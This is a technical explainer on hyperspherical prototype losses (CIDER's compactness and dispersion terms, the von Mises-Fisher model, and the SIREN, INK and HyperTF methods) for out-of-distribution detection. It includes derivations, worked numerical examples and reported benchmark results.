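# Compactness and Dispersion Prototype Losses on the Unit Hypersphere

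## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance on a sphere

An image classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, including inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying those inputs. Compactness and dispersion losses are training objectives for this task. They place the network's output for each input on the surface of a sphere of radius one, usually in 128 dimensions, pull it towards a representative point for its class (a prototype), and push the prototypes of different classes apart. Once the known classes form tight, widely spaced clusters, an input that lands far from every cluster probably belongs to none of them. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, which later methods built on. Some of these, such as PALM, give each class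 several prototypes.

### The detection task and its two measures

A network trained to tell cats from dogs has a final layer, a softmax, that converts scores for the two classes into probabilities that sum to one. Given a photograph of a fox, it might output 85% dog, with no indication that the fox belongs to neither class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the average probability of its predicted class was 91%. They also found that this probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, so a simple cut-off on it works as a baseline detector. Distance-based methods such as CIDER ignore the probability and measure how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the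 training images.

Inputs from the classes a network was trained on are in-distribution (ID), and all other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Only the class matters, so for a network trained on cats and dogs, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID. A fox is near-OOD because it closely resembles the training classes, and a close-up of a brick wall is far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts OOD images this way, by content, when the known classes come from small datasets. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover so much that resemblance is hard to judge, it labels the images that existing detectors handle worst as near-OOD.

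A detector gives each input a score, higher for familiar-looking inputs, and accepts the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold using ID data alone, at the value that 95% of ID inputs reach, because nobody can list in advance the unfamiliar inputs a deployed network will receive. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold, so lower is better. Suppose we set the threshold so that 950 of 1,000 held-out cat and dog photographs pass. If 50 out of 200 fox photographs also pass, FPR95 is 25%.

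AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Suppose the ID scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the OOD scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The ID input scores higher in five of the six ID–OOD pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is five sixths, or 83%. A threshold low enough to accept all three ID inputs also accepts one of the two OOD inputs, so the false positive rate is 50%. The two measures differ because the lowest-scoring few per cent of ID inputs set the threshold for FPR95, while AUROC averages over all ID inputs.

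FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because the metric depends on which class counts as positive. Ming and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

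### From an image to a point on the sphere

An image passes through two networks in sequence. The encoder, typically a ResNet (a standard convolutional architecture), turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the penultimate features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) trains a ResNet-18 on small images, which produces 512 of these features. A much smaller network, the projection head, maps them to 128 numbers. Dividing the resulting vector by its length then keeps only its direction. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), as does (30, 40). Every output therefore lies on the unit sphere, or hypersphere, and is called a hyperspherical embedding, written $z$.

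Closeness on the unit hypersphere is measured by angle. The dot product of two vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, and −1 when they are opposite. The square of the straight-line distance between them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so ranking neighbours by cosine or by distance gives the same order. For example, two embeddings 60° apart have a cosine of 0.5 and a distance of 1. Unlike on a globe, two directions picked at random in 128 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, mostly between 80° and 100° apart, so a great many classes can sit at wide angles from one another.

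The training loss acts on the 128-dimensional $z$, but at test time researchers usually remove the projection head and score the penultimate features, rescaled to length one. Sun and colleagues compared the two layers on a network trained on ImageNet, and the penultimate features did better on every OOD test set. They suggest this is probably because the wider layer preserves more information. Since the loss does not directly constrain the penultimate layer, an arrangement learned on the 128-dimensional sphere helps detection only to the extent that the penultimate features share it.

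In the same ImageNet experiments, rescaling features to unit length cut the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour detector from about 99% to about 38%. Sun and colleagues explain that ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, so two ID images can lie far apart in raw distance even when their features point in similar directions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that this pattern of lengths holds generally, but they also found that rescaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis score described below across 44 ImageNet models. Many of those models were trained without a spherical loss, so the benefit of rescaling is separate from anything such a loss adds.

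### Two ways to score distance

The first score uses the k-th nearest neighbour, or KNN. The detector stores the rescaled features of the training images, computes the distance from a new input to each of them, and takes the k-th smallest distance, $r_k$. The score is $-r_k$, so a larger distance gives a lower score. For example, if k is 3 and the four training images closest to a fox are at distances 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then $r_3$ is 0.8. The one odd training image at 0.4 cannot by itself give the fox a high score. The calculation doesn't use class labels.

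Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a network trained on ten classes and k = 200 for one trained on a hundred. Ming and colleagues used 100 and 300, and reported similar results for values from 10 to 500. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but it needs the training features, though a small sample of them can work nearly as well. On ImageNet, keeping 1% of the features and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 raised the average FPR95 only from 38.47% to 39.18%.

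The second score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought to this task. They compute the mean feature vector $m_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. The score of an input with features $f(x)$ is

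$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-m_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-m_c),$$

that is, the negated distance to the closest class mean, with each direction weighted by the inverse of its spread. In two dimensions, let the variance be 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. An input 2 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 4/4 = 1. An input only 1 unit away along the second axis has a distance of 1/0.25 = 4 and looks far more suspicious, although it is closer in the ordinary sense.

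Some evidence supports this weighting. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) examined features one direction at a time, with CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) as ID and CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes) as OOD. The directions with the largest spread dominated ordinary distance but separated the two sets least. The score's weakness is that it models every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested their features for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class.

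### Features trained to classify

Both scores depend on the quality of the features they measure. Before CIDER, the favoured features came from training with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). SupCon pulls each image's embedding towards those of all other images of the same class in the training batch and pushes it away from the rest of the batch. Khosla and colleagues designed it for classification. After training, they discard the projection head and fit a linear classifier to the frozen features. They report 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-200, 0.8 points above the previous best for that architecture.

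Two detectors then used SupCon features without modifying them. SSD+, from Sehwag and colleagues, applies the Mahalanobis distance, and KNN+, from Sun and colleagues, applies the nearest-neighbour distance. Sehwag and colleagues fitted one mean and one covariance to all the ID data because that did better in their tests than using the class labels, but Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting a Gaussian to each class. Neither score is always better. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Ming and colleagues found that KNN did better than Mahalanobis on SupCon features and slightly worse on CIDER's features.

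CIDER was motivated by a weakness in the features that off-the-shelf contrastive losses produce. Ming and colleagues argue that these losses suffice for classifying ID inputs but make no provision for unknown ones. A classifier needs only a boundary between cats and dogs, and that boundary can run through a narrow gap. Suppose the cat and dog clusters have centres 50° apart and a typical image lies within 20° of its own centre. Classification works well, but a fox that lands midway is 25° from each centre, barely farther out than an ordinary dog. If the centres were 90° apart, a fox midway between them would be 45° from each and would stand out. Ming and colleagues therefore picture OOD inputs as lying between the ID clusters, rather than far away from them as in the older view.

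The argument assumes that foxes stay in the gap between cats and dogs as it widens, rather than moving with one of the clusters. Foxes are not in the training data, so no term of the loss determines where their embeddings land, and the assumption has to be tested by experiment. Ming and colleagues report that SupCon on CIFAR-10 gives an "average angular distance between ID and OOD data" of only 29.86 degrees, which they call too small. They later define this distance as the typical angle from an OOD embedding to its nearest prototype minus the same angle for an ID embedding. Whether 29.86 degrees is small depends on what another loss achieves on the same images.

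### The usual test images

Most experiments in this literature train on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square, but CIFAR-100 is much harder as an ID set. Ming and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a deeper ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still uses CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 for its core experiments. The OOD images come from five datasets: SVHN (house-number digits), Textures (surface patterns), and Places365, LSUN and iSUN (all scenes). Papers commonly report FPR95 and AUROC for each dataset, then the plain average of the five.

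Such averages hide the effect of some arbitrary choices in preparing the test images. Liang and colleagues made two versions of LSUN, one by cropping 32-pixel patches from the scenes and one by shrinking whole scenes to that size. One detector, applied to a network trained on CIFAR-100, had an FPR95 of 17.6% on the patches and 44.0% on the shrunken scenes, although both sets came from the same photographs. Sun and colleagues use the patches in their main comparison.

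A larger problem is that none of the five usual test sets covers near-OOD inputs like the fox, the case that motivates CIDER. Zhang and colleagues class SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far-OOD for both CIFAR sets, and LSUN and iSUN are also far-OOD because they contain scenes. Training on CIFAR-10, which includes cats and dogs, and testing on CIFAR-100, which includes foxes, comes closer to the near-OOD case. When Sun and colleagues did this with KNN+, 38.83% of the CIFAR-100 images were accepted as CIFAR-10 images, compared with an average of 11.07% for the five usual sets.

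## The von Mises-Fisher model of a class and the pull to its prototype

CIDER models the embeddings of each class as a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a round cloud on the sphere centred on the class prototype. Its compactness loss, which pulls each embedding towards the right prototype, follows from this model in a few lines of algebra. One can also use the model to score new inputs, treating an input as suspicious if its embedding has low density under every class. That score depends on the embeddings actually following the model, which the loss does not guarantee.

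### A round cloud on the sphere

The usual model for such a cloud is the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, which *Directional Statistics-based Deep Metric Learning for Image Classification and Retrieval* (2018) applied to images before CIDER did. For a unit vector $z$ in $d$ dimensions, the density of class $c$ is

$$p(z \mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the prototype and $\kappa \ge 0$ is the concentration. Since $\mu_c^\top z$ is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the prototype, the density depends on that angle alone. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability over the sphere equal one. Its reciprocal is

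$$\frac{1}{Z_d(\kappa)} = (2\pi)^{\nu+1}\,\frac{I_\nu(\kappa)}{\kappa^{\nu}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{d}{2} - 1.$$

Here $I_\nu$ is a modified Bessel function of the first kind, which standard software can evaluate. In three dimensions $Z_d(\kappa)$ simplifies to $\kappa/(4\pi\sinh\kappa)$.

A vMF distribution is an isotropic Gaussian restricted to the unit sphere. The squared distance between two unit vectors at angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so a Gaussian with variance $1/\kappa$ around $\mu_c$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\cos\theta)$ on the sphere. Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises-Fisher Loss*, note that the vMF distribution has the maximum entropy on the sphere for a given mean direction and spread, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those two.

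When $\kappa$ is 0, the exponential is 1 everywhere and the density is uniform over the sphere. As $\kappa$ grows, the embeddings concentrate around the prototype. At $\kappa = 10$, the density 60° from the prototype is $e^{-5}$ times the peak, or about 0.7%. The concentration also depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, $\kappa = 10$ gives an average cosine of 0.90 between embedding and prototype. In 128 dimensions, the average cosine is only 0.08 and the typical angle is about 85°, because most of the sphere's area lies near 90° from the prototype and outweighs the low density there. CIDER trains with $\kappa = 10$ in 128 dimensions, and a later section compares that value with the spread of real clusters.

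To estimate $\kappa$ from data, researchers average the unit vectors of a class. The average is long if the vectors agree and short if they point in many directions. If its length is $\bar R$, then

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\bar R\,(d - \bar R^2)}{1 - \bar R^2}.$$

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) estimated $\kappa$ this way for AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as a unit vector of 64 numbers. In the US state of Maine, $\kappa$ was about 137 for cultivated land and 159 for other land, which by the formula above correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.80 and 0.82.

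### From the density to the compactness loss

Bayes' rule turns the class densities into the probability that an embedding belongs to each class. If all $C$ classes are equally frequent, each has a prior probability of $1/C$. If they also share one $\kappa$, then

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\frac{1}{C} Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_{j} \frac{1}{C} Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\,\mu_j^\top z)} = \frac{\exp(\mu_c^\top z/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

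Both $1/C$ and $Z_d(\kappa)$ appear in every term and cancel, so we don't have to compute the Bessel function in $Z_d(\kappa)$. The result is a softmax over the cosines between the embedding and the prototypes, each divided by the temperature $\tau$. The most probable class is the one whose prototype makes the smallest angle with the embedding.

Ming and colleagues train the network to make this probability high for the correct class. Their compactness loss is the average negative logarithm over the $N$ training embeddings, where $c(i)$ is the class of embedding $i$:

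$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)}.$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.1 and give this loss a weight of 2 when they add it to the dispersion loss. They describe minimising this loss as maximum likelihood estimation. The likelihood is that of the labels given the embeddings, not that of the embeddings themselves.

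Ordinary classifiers come close to this form. A standard final layer scores class $c$ by the dot product of a weight vector $w_c$ with the features $a$, which equals $\|w_c\|\,\|a\|\cos\theta$. Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, point out that this is the vMF classifier with $\|w_c\|\,\|a\|$ as the concentration. The match is exact only if that product is the same for every class. To see how much the lengths matter, they rescaled both vectors to length one in nine networks already trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.1% for a ResNet-18 and from 79.3% to 78.9% for the much larger ResNeXt-101. The angles therefore carried most of the class information, even though the networks were not trained with a spherical loss.

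### What one training step does

For a single embedding $z$ of class $c$, with the prototypes held fixed, the loss is

$$\ell(z) = -\frac{\mu_c^\top z}{\tau} + \log\sum_j \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_j^\top z}{\tau}\right).$$

The derivative of the first part is $-\mu_c/\tau$. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of the $\mu_j/\tau$, weighted by the softmax probabilities $p_j = P(j \mid z)$. Together they give

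$$\nabla_z\,\ell = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,\mu_j - \mu_c\Big).$$

Gradient descent moves $z$ in the opposite direction. Separating the correct class from the others, the step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_c)\,\mu_c - \sum_{j\neq c} p_j\,\mu_j\Big].$$

The embedding moves towards its own prototype with weight $1-p_c$ and away from each wrong prototype with weight $p_j$. The probabilities sum to one, so the pull has the same weight as all the pushes combined. The loss is named for the pull, but it also pushes, most strongly away from the wrong prototype with the highest probability.

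As an example, suppose three prototypes lie on a circle, with cat at 0°, dog at 90° and truck at 180°, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The embedding of a cat photograph is at 40°, slightly closer to cat than to dog. The last column of this table gives each prototype's contribution to the turn towards 0°, after multiplying by $1/\tau$.

| Prototype | Cosine with the embedding | Probability | Weight in the step | Contribution to the turn |
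|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 0° | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.45, towards | 0.58 |
| Dog, 90° | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.43, away | 0.65 |
| Truck, 180° | −0.77 | 0.03 | 0.03, away | 0.03 |

The push away from dog turns the embedding slightly more than the pull towards cat does. The embedding is (0.766, 0.643) and the downhill direction is (0.957, −0.855). A step of size 0.1 gives (0.862, 0.557), and rescaling to length one puts the embedding at 33°. The probability of cat rises from 0.55 to 0.63, and the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.46. In real training the step changes the network's weights, so the embedding follows this direction only approximately, and other images also influence it.

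The embedding would move past the cat prototype, because the push away from dog is still there at 0°. The loss is lowest at about −28°, on the far side of the cat prototype from dog. In CIDER each prototype is a moving average of its class's embeddings, so the cat prototype would follow them away from dog. The compactness loss therefore spreads the classes to some extent even without a dispersion loss.

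The pull also weakens quickly once an embedding is classified with high confidence. With prototypes 90° apart and $\tau = 0.1$, an embedding 20° from its own prototype in the direction of the other already has $p_c = 0.997$, so the pull has a weight of 0.003. The loss therefore makes clusters compact relative to the gaps between prototypes but does little to tighten them further.

### Why the clusters need not follow the model

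The loss classifies by angle by construction, but it does not force the embeddings of each class to follow a vMF distribution with $\kappa = 1/\tau$. The derivation can suggest that it does, and Ming and colleagues write that their loss optimises the embeddings "into a mixture of vMF distributions".

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\log P(c \mid z) = \log p(z \mid c) - \log p(z) - \log C,$$

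where $p(z)$ is the overall density, averaged over the classes. Fitting a vMF distribution to a class means making the first term on the right large. The compactness loss maximises the left side, so it also subtracts $\log p(z)$. Many different arrangements of the embeddings give the same left side. Multiply every class density by the same positive function of $z$, and that function cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. The class densities can then have almost any shape, provided that they have it in common.

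If half of the cat embeddings on a circle lie exactly 30° to the left of the cat prototype and half exactly 30° to the right, their average direction is still the prototype. The classifier labels all of them correctly with high confidence if the only other class lies on the opposite side of the circle. The loss does not compare these two clumps with a vMF distribution, because it is a sum over individual embeddings with no term for the shape of the whole set. Further training would pull both clumps toward the prototype. With fixed prototypes and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when all embeddings of a class are at one point, which corresponds to an infinite $\kappa$, not $1/\tau$.

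There is little direct evidence on whether classes have the vMF shape. Seo and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with only two penultimate features, so they could plot the directions on a circle, and judged by eye that each class came to follow its vMF curve during training. This setting is far from 128 dimensions and a hundred classes. Mughees and colleagues warn that unit length makes a directional model appropriate but does not guarantee that any particular one fits. Their cultivated class mixes potatoes, hay, blueberries and other crops, and they saw sub-clusters in low-dimensional plots. They therefore treat $\kappa$ as a summary of spread, not as evidence for the model.

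Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) observe in *MARVEL* that earlier vMF classifiers, including CIDER's, reduce to scaled cosine similarity, which limits the shape of the boundaries between classes. To get curved boundaries, they replace the cosine with a class score built from changes in the log-partition function, the logarithm of $1/Z_d$. On images of retinas, skin and tissue, their full method cut the average FPR95 by 8.45%, 13.02% and 36.90% relative to earlier methods. It also combines several classifiers and trains on auxiliary outlier images, so it is unclear from these figures how much the curved boundaries contribute.

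### A separate concentration for each class

Some classes vary more than others, so a single $\kappa$ may fit none of them well. If each class has its own $\kappa_c$, the normalising factors differ and no longer cancel:

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa_c)\exp(\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top z)}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j\,\mu_j^\top z)}.$$

When $\kappa$ differs between classes, the class with the nearest prototype is not always the most probable. In three dimensions, for example, a tight class with $\kappa = 10$ has a peak density of 1.59, and a loose one with $\kappa = 2$ has a peak of 0.32. For an input at equal angles from both prototypes, the tight class is more probable if the angle is below about 37°, and the loose class is more probable beyond that. Without $Z_d$, the tight class would be more probable at every angle below 90°. A density threshold of 0.1 accepts inputs within 44° of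 the tight prototype and within 66° of the loose one, so the detector adapts to each class.

SIREN uses this version of the model. Du, Gozum, Ming and Li presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, and Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, describes it in detail. It applies to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. An OOD input here is a single object, such as an animal that a street-scene detector labels as a pedestrian. A small projection head turns the detector's features for each object into a unit vector $r$, with 16 dimensions for one training set and 64 for the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above:

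$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SIREN}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{Z_d(\kappa_{y_i})\exp(\kappa_{y_i}\mu_{y_i}^\top r_i)}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\exp(\kappa_j\mu_j^\top r_i)},$$

where $M$ is the number of objects and $y_i$ is the label of object $i$. Every $\kappa_c$ starts at 10, and gradient descent adjusts it along with the network's weights. The prototypes are moving averages, as in CIDER. Du adds this loss, with a weight of 1.5, to the detector's usual losses for labels and boxes.

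At test time SIREN can score a new object by the highest density that any class assigns to it:

$$S(r) = \max_c\; Z_d(\hat\kappa_c)\exp(\hat\kappa_c\,\mu_c^\top r),$$

where $\hat\kappa_c$ is the learned concentration. This needs no covariance matrix and no stored training data. Du also tried the nearest-neighbour (KNN) score on the same vectors, with $k = 10$.

The training sets were PASCAL VOC, with 20 everyday categories, and BDD100K, with 10 kinds of road user, vehicle and sign. The OOD objects came from two other photograph collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC as percentages, with MS-COCO as the OOD set. Deformable DETR is a transformer-based detector, and Faster R-CNN is an older convolutional one.

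| Detector and training set | KNN score without SIREN's loss | SIREN with vMF score | SIREN with KNN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, PASCAL VOC | 91.80 / 62.15 | 75.49 / 76.10 | 64.77 / 78.23 |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | 64.75 / 80.90 | 67.54 / 80.06 | 53.97 / 86.56 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 52.67 / 87.14 | 64.68 / 85.36 | 47.45 / 89.67 |

With the KNN score, the loss lowers FPR95 by 5 to 27 points, and the detector's accuracy on its known classes stays the same or rises slightly. On Faster R-CNN, SIREN performs about as well as VOS, which trains on synthetic outliers, and takes about half as long to train.

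The vMF score performs much worse. It does worse than KNN in every row, even though both use vectors trained with the vMF loss. In two of the three rows it also does worse than KNN applied to a detector trained without SIREN's loss. This pattern would appear if the clusters did not have the vMF shape, since KNN assumes no shape.

Letting $\kappa$ vary by class brings only a small benefit. With the KNN score on PASCAL VOC, learned concentrations gave an AUROC of 78.23%, against 77.67% for the best single fixed value, $\kappa = 10$. Adding a nonlinearity to the projection head mattered more, raising the AUROC of the vMF score from 71.73% to 76.10%. Du also replaced the learned $\hat\kappa_c$ in the vMF score with values estimated from the spread of the finished embeddings. This raised FPR95 from 75.49% to 78.60% on MS-COCO and barely changed it on OpenImages. Du attributes the difference to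 imprecision in the estimate. The learned values may instead never have measured spread, since they were trained to classify well.

Concentration can also vary from one input to the next. Scott and colleagues treat each embedding as a vMF distribution, with the length of the network's raw output as its $\kappa$. A short output gives a nearly uniform distribution, which expresses uncertainty about the input. A drawback is that the model has to average the class probability over random samples at test time.

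### Reading a classifier as a density

With one shared $\kappa$, the model gives a simple formula for the density of an input over all classes together. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use it in a method called INK, short for intrinsic likelihood. They train with the same softmax over cosines as CIDER's compactness loss, without a dispersion loss, and score an input by

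$$S(z) = \tau\log\sum_{j}\exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau).$$

Averaging the class densities gives $p(z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa)}{C}\sum_j \exp(\mu_j^\top z/\tau)$, so $S(z)$ equals $\tau\log p(z)$ plus a constant, and $S(z)$ and $p(z)$ rank inputs in the same order.

The density contains information that the class probability lacks. Suppose the cat prototype is at 0° and the dog prototype at 90° on a circle, with $\tau = 0.1$. An input at −60°, on the side of cat away from dog, is 150° from dog, so its probability of being a cat exceeds 99.999%. But its density is under 1% of that at the cat prototype, and $S$ falls from 1.00 to 0.50. A fox midway between the prototypes has $S = 0.78$. The fox scores clearly lower than the cat prototype only when the clouds are narrow relative to the gap between them. At $\tau = 0.5$ the cat prototype scores 1.06 and the fox 1.05, because the two wide clouds overlap and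 add up between the prototypes.

INK's score is similar to SIREN's, but it sums the class densities instead of taking the largest. Burapacheep and Li list SIREN's score as the largest class probability, but Du's formula is the largest class density.

Burapacheep and Li report these FPR95 values, in per cent. The last column is for the plain softmax probability of an ordinary classifier.

| Training set and OOD group | INK | CIDER | KNN+ | Softmax probability |
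|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 15.27 | 24.24 | 21.87 | 51.45 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 48.15 | 57.42 | 53.35 | 56.87 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 44.51 | 48.33 | 46.91 | 64.14 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 61.83 | 63.24 | 59.30 | 58.84 |

INK leads by a wide margin on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it leads by less on far-OOD inputs and does worse than both KNN+ and the plain softmax probability on near-OOD inputs. The comparison with CIDER changes both the training loss and the score, so it cannot show which accounts for the gain. The computational advantage is clearer. INK compares an input with one prototype per class, which took under a microsecond per ImageNet image, whereas a KNN search through all 1.2 million training embeddings took 336 microseconds.

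The score also extends to classes of unequal frequency. The priors then no longer cancel, so each term of the sum keeps its class prior. Burapacheep and Li tested this version on CIFAR-10 after removing half of the training images from five of the ten classes. INK's average far-OOD FPR95 was 19.48%, compared with 40.15% for ASH, a detector that prunes a network's activations.

How far $S$ can be interpreted as a likelihood is open to dispute. Burapacheep and Li criticise an older detector, the energy score, which applies the same formula to the unconstrained class scores (logits) of an ordinary classifier. They show that multiplying the joint density of inputs and classes by any positive function of the input leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the energy score need not track the density. INK avoids part of this problem because vMF densities on the sphere are normalised. But its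 training loss fits only the class probabilities, which the same multiplication still leaves unchanged. $S$ equals the log density if the embeddings follow the vMF mixture, but the loss does not ensure that they do.

Burapacheep and Li reply, in effect, that training raises $S$ for ID inputs because the term for the correct class dominates the sum. That is plausible for the training classes, but it does not determine $S$ for unfamiliar inputs, since none of them are used in training. The case for INK therefore rests more on its detection results than on the theorem.

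### The same likelihood for time series

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the vMF softmax to signals such as heart recordings and motion-sensor readings. Their method, HyperTF, uses one encoder for the signal over time and another for its frequency content, computed with a Fourier transform. Each encoder produces a 128-dimensional unit vector, $z_t$ or $z_f$. The compactness loss applies to each vector separately, with one shared set of prototypes and $\tau = 0.025$, which corresponds to $\kappa = 40$. A further term, $1 - z_t^\top z_f$, pulls the two vectors of the same signal together. The prototypes are trainable parameters, not moving averages as in CIDER.

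Lunardi and colleagues tested HyperTF on 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for single-channel signals and UEA for multi-channel ones. They used each dataset in turn as ID and the others as OOD. Datasets from the same kind of source, such as two sets of heart recordings, counted as near-OOD. On near-OOD inputs, HyperTF had an average FPR95 of 12.91% on UCR and 6.05% on UEA, against 15.38% and 13.81% for CIDER. SSD+ had 12.93% and 10.03%, so it nearly matched HyperTF on UCR. HyperTF also has a second encoder, so these results don't compare the losses alone.

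Their step-by-step experiment on UEA better isolates the effect of the spherical softmax. They began with an ordinary softmax classifier on the time signal alone and replaced its class scores with cosines to prototypes. Near-OOD FPR95 fell from 20.71% to 11.64% with the KNN score, but only from 11.22% to 9.05% with Mahalanobis++, the Mahalanobis score on features rescaled to length one. An ordinary classifier can therefore get much of the spherical loss's benefit by using a better OOD score.

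They also added a loss of $1 - \mu_c^\top z$ to a version of the model without the frequency encoder. Up to a constant and a scale factor, this is the negative log density of the correct class under the vMF model, so it strengthens the pull without adding any push. The results barely changed. Near-OOD FPR95 under Mahalanobis++ was 5.92% with the extra term and 5.87% without it. Adding CIDER's dispersion loss instead raised FPR95 to 6.54%.

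HyperTF does not score inputs by vMF density in its main results, but one of its comparisons may conflict with INK. For a model also trained on auxiliary outliers, Mahalanobis++ reached an AUROC of 98.23% on near-OOD inputs from UEA, and the cosine to the nearest class mean reached 94.11%. The energy score reached 54.34%, close to chance. If the energy score was computed from the cosines divided by $\tau$, it is the same as INK's score, and the result is strong evidence against interpreting the classifier as a density. Lunardi and colleagues do not specify which class scores they used to compute it.

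## The push between prototypes

The compactness loss pushes the classes apart to some extent, but this push fades once the network classifies an embedding confidently, even if the clusters are still close together. CIDER therefore adds a dispersion loss, which acts directly on the prototypes. Ming and colleagues call dispersion the key to strong OOD detection. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the dispersion loss raised the average AUROC by 2 points, but the whole gain came from one of the five test sets.

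### The dispersion loss

For $C$ classes with prototypes $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left[\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)\right].$$

For each class $i$, we divide the cosine between its prototype and every other prototype by the temperature $\tau$, exponentiate the results and average them. We then take the logarithm, which returns the result to the scale of the cosines divided by $\tau$, and average over the classes. With CIDER's $\tau$ of 0.1, the loss is 5 if every pair of prototypes is 60° apart and 0 if every pair is at a right angle.

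This formula compares only prototypes. CIDER's prototypes are moving averages of image embeddings, so the push reaches the network only through the embeddings that enter each average, as the next section explains. An earlier loss by Wang and Isola spreads the embeddings of individual images evenly over the sphere without using labels. CIDER spreads only the prototypes, so images of one class can stay together. It also compares far fewer pairs, since a hundred classes have 4,950 pairs of prototypes, while a batch of 512 images, each augmented twice, has over half a million pairs of embeddings.

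The exponential makes the closest pairs dominate. The gradient of class $i$'s term with respect to its own prototype is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\mu_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_k/\tau)}.$$

Gradient descent would move $\mu_i$ away from every other prototype $\mu_j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, and these weights sum to one. Suppose the dog prototype is 60° from the cat prototype and the other 98 are all 90° from it. Dog contributes $e^5 \approx 148$ to the sum and each of the others contributes 1, so dog gets 60% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.4%. If the loss were a plain average of cosines, each of the 99 would get about 1%.

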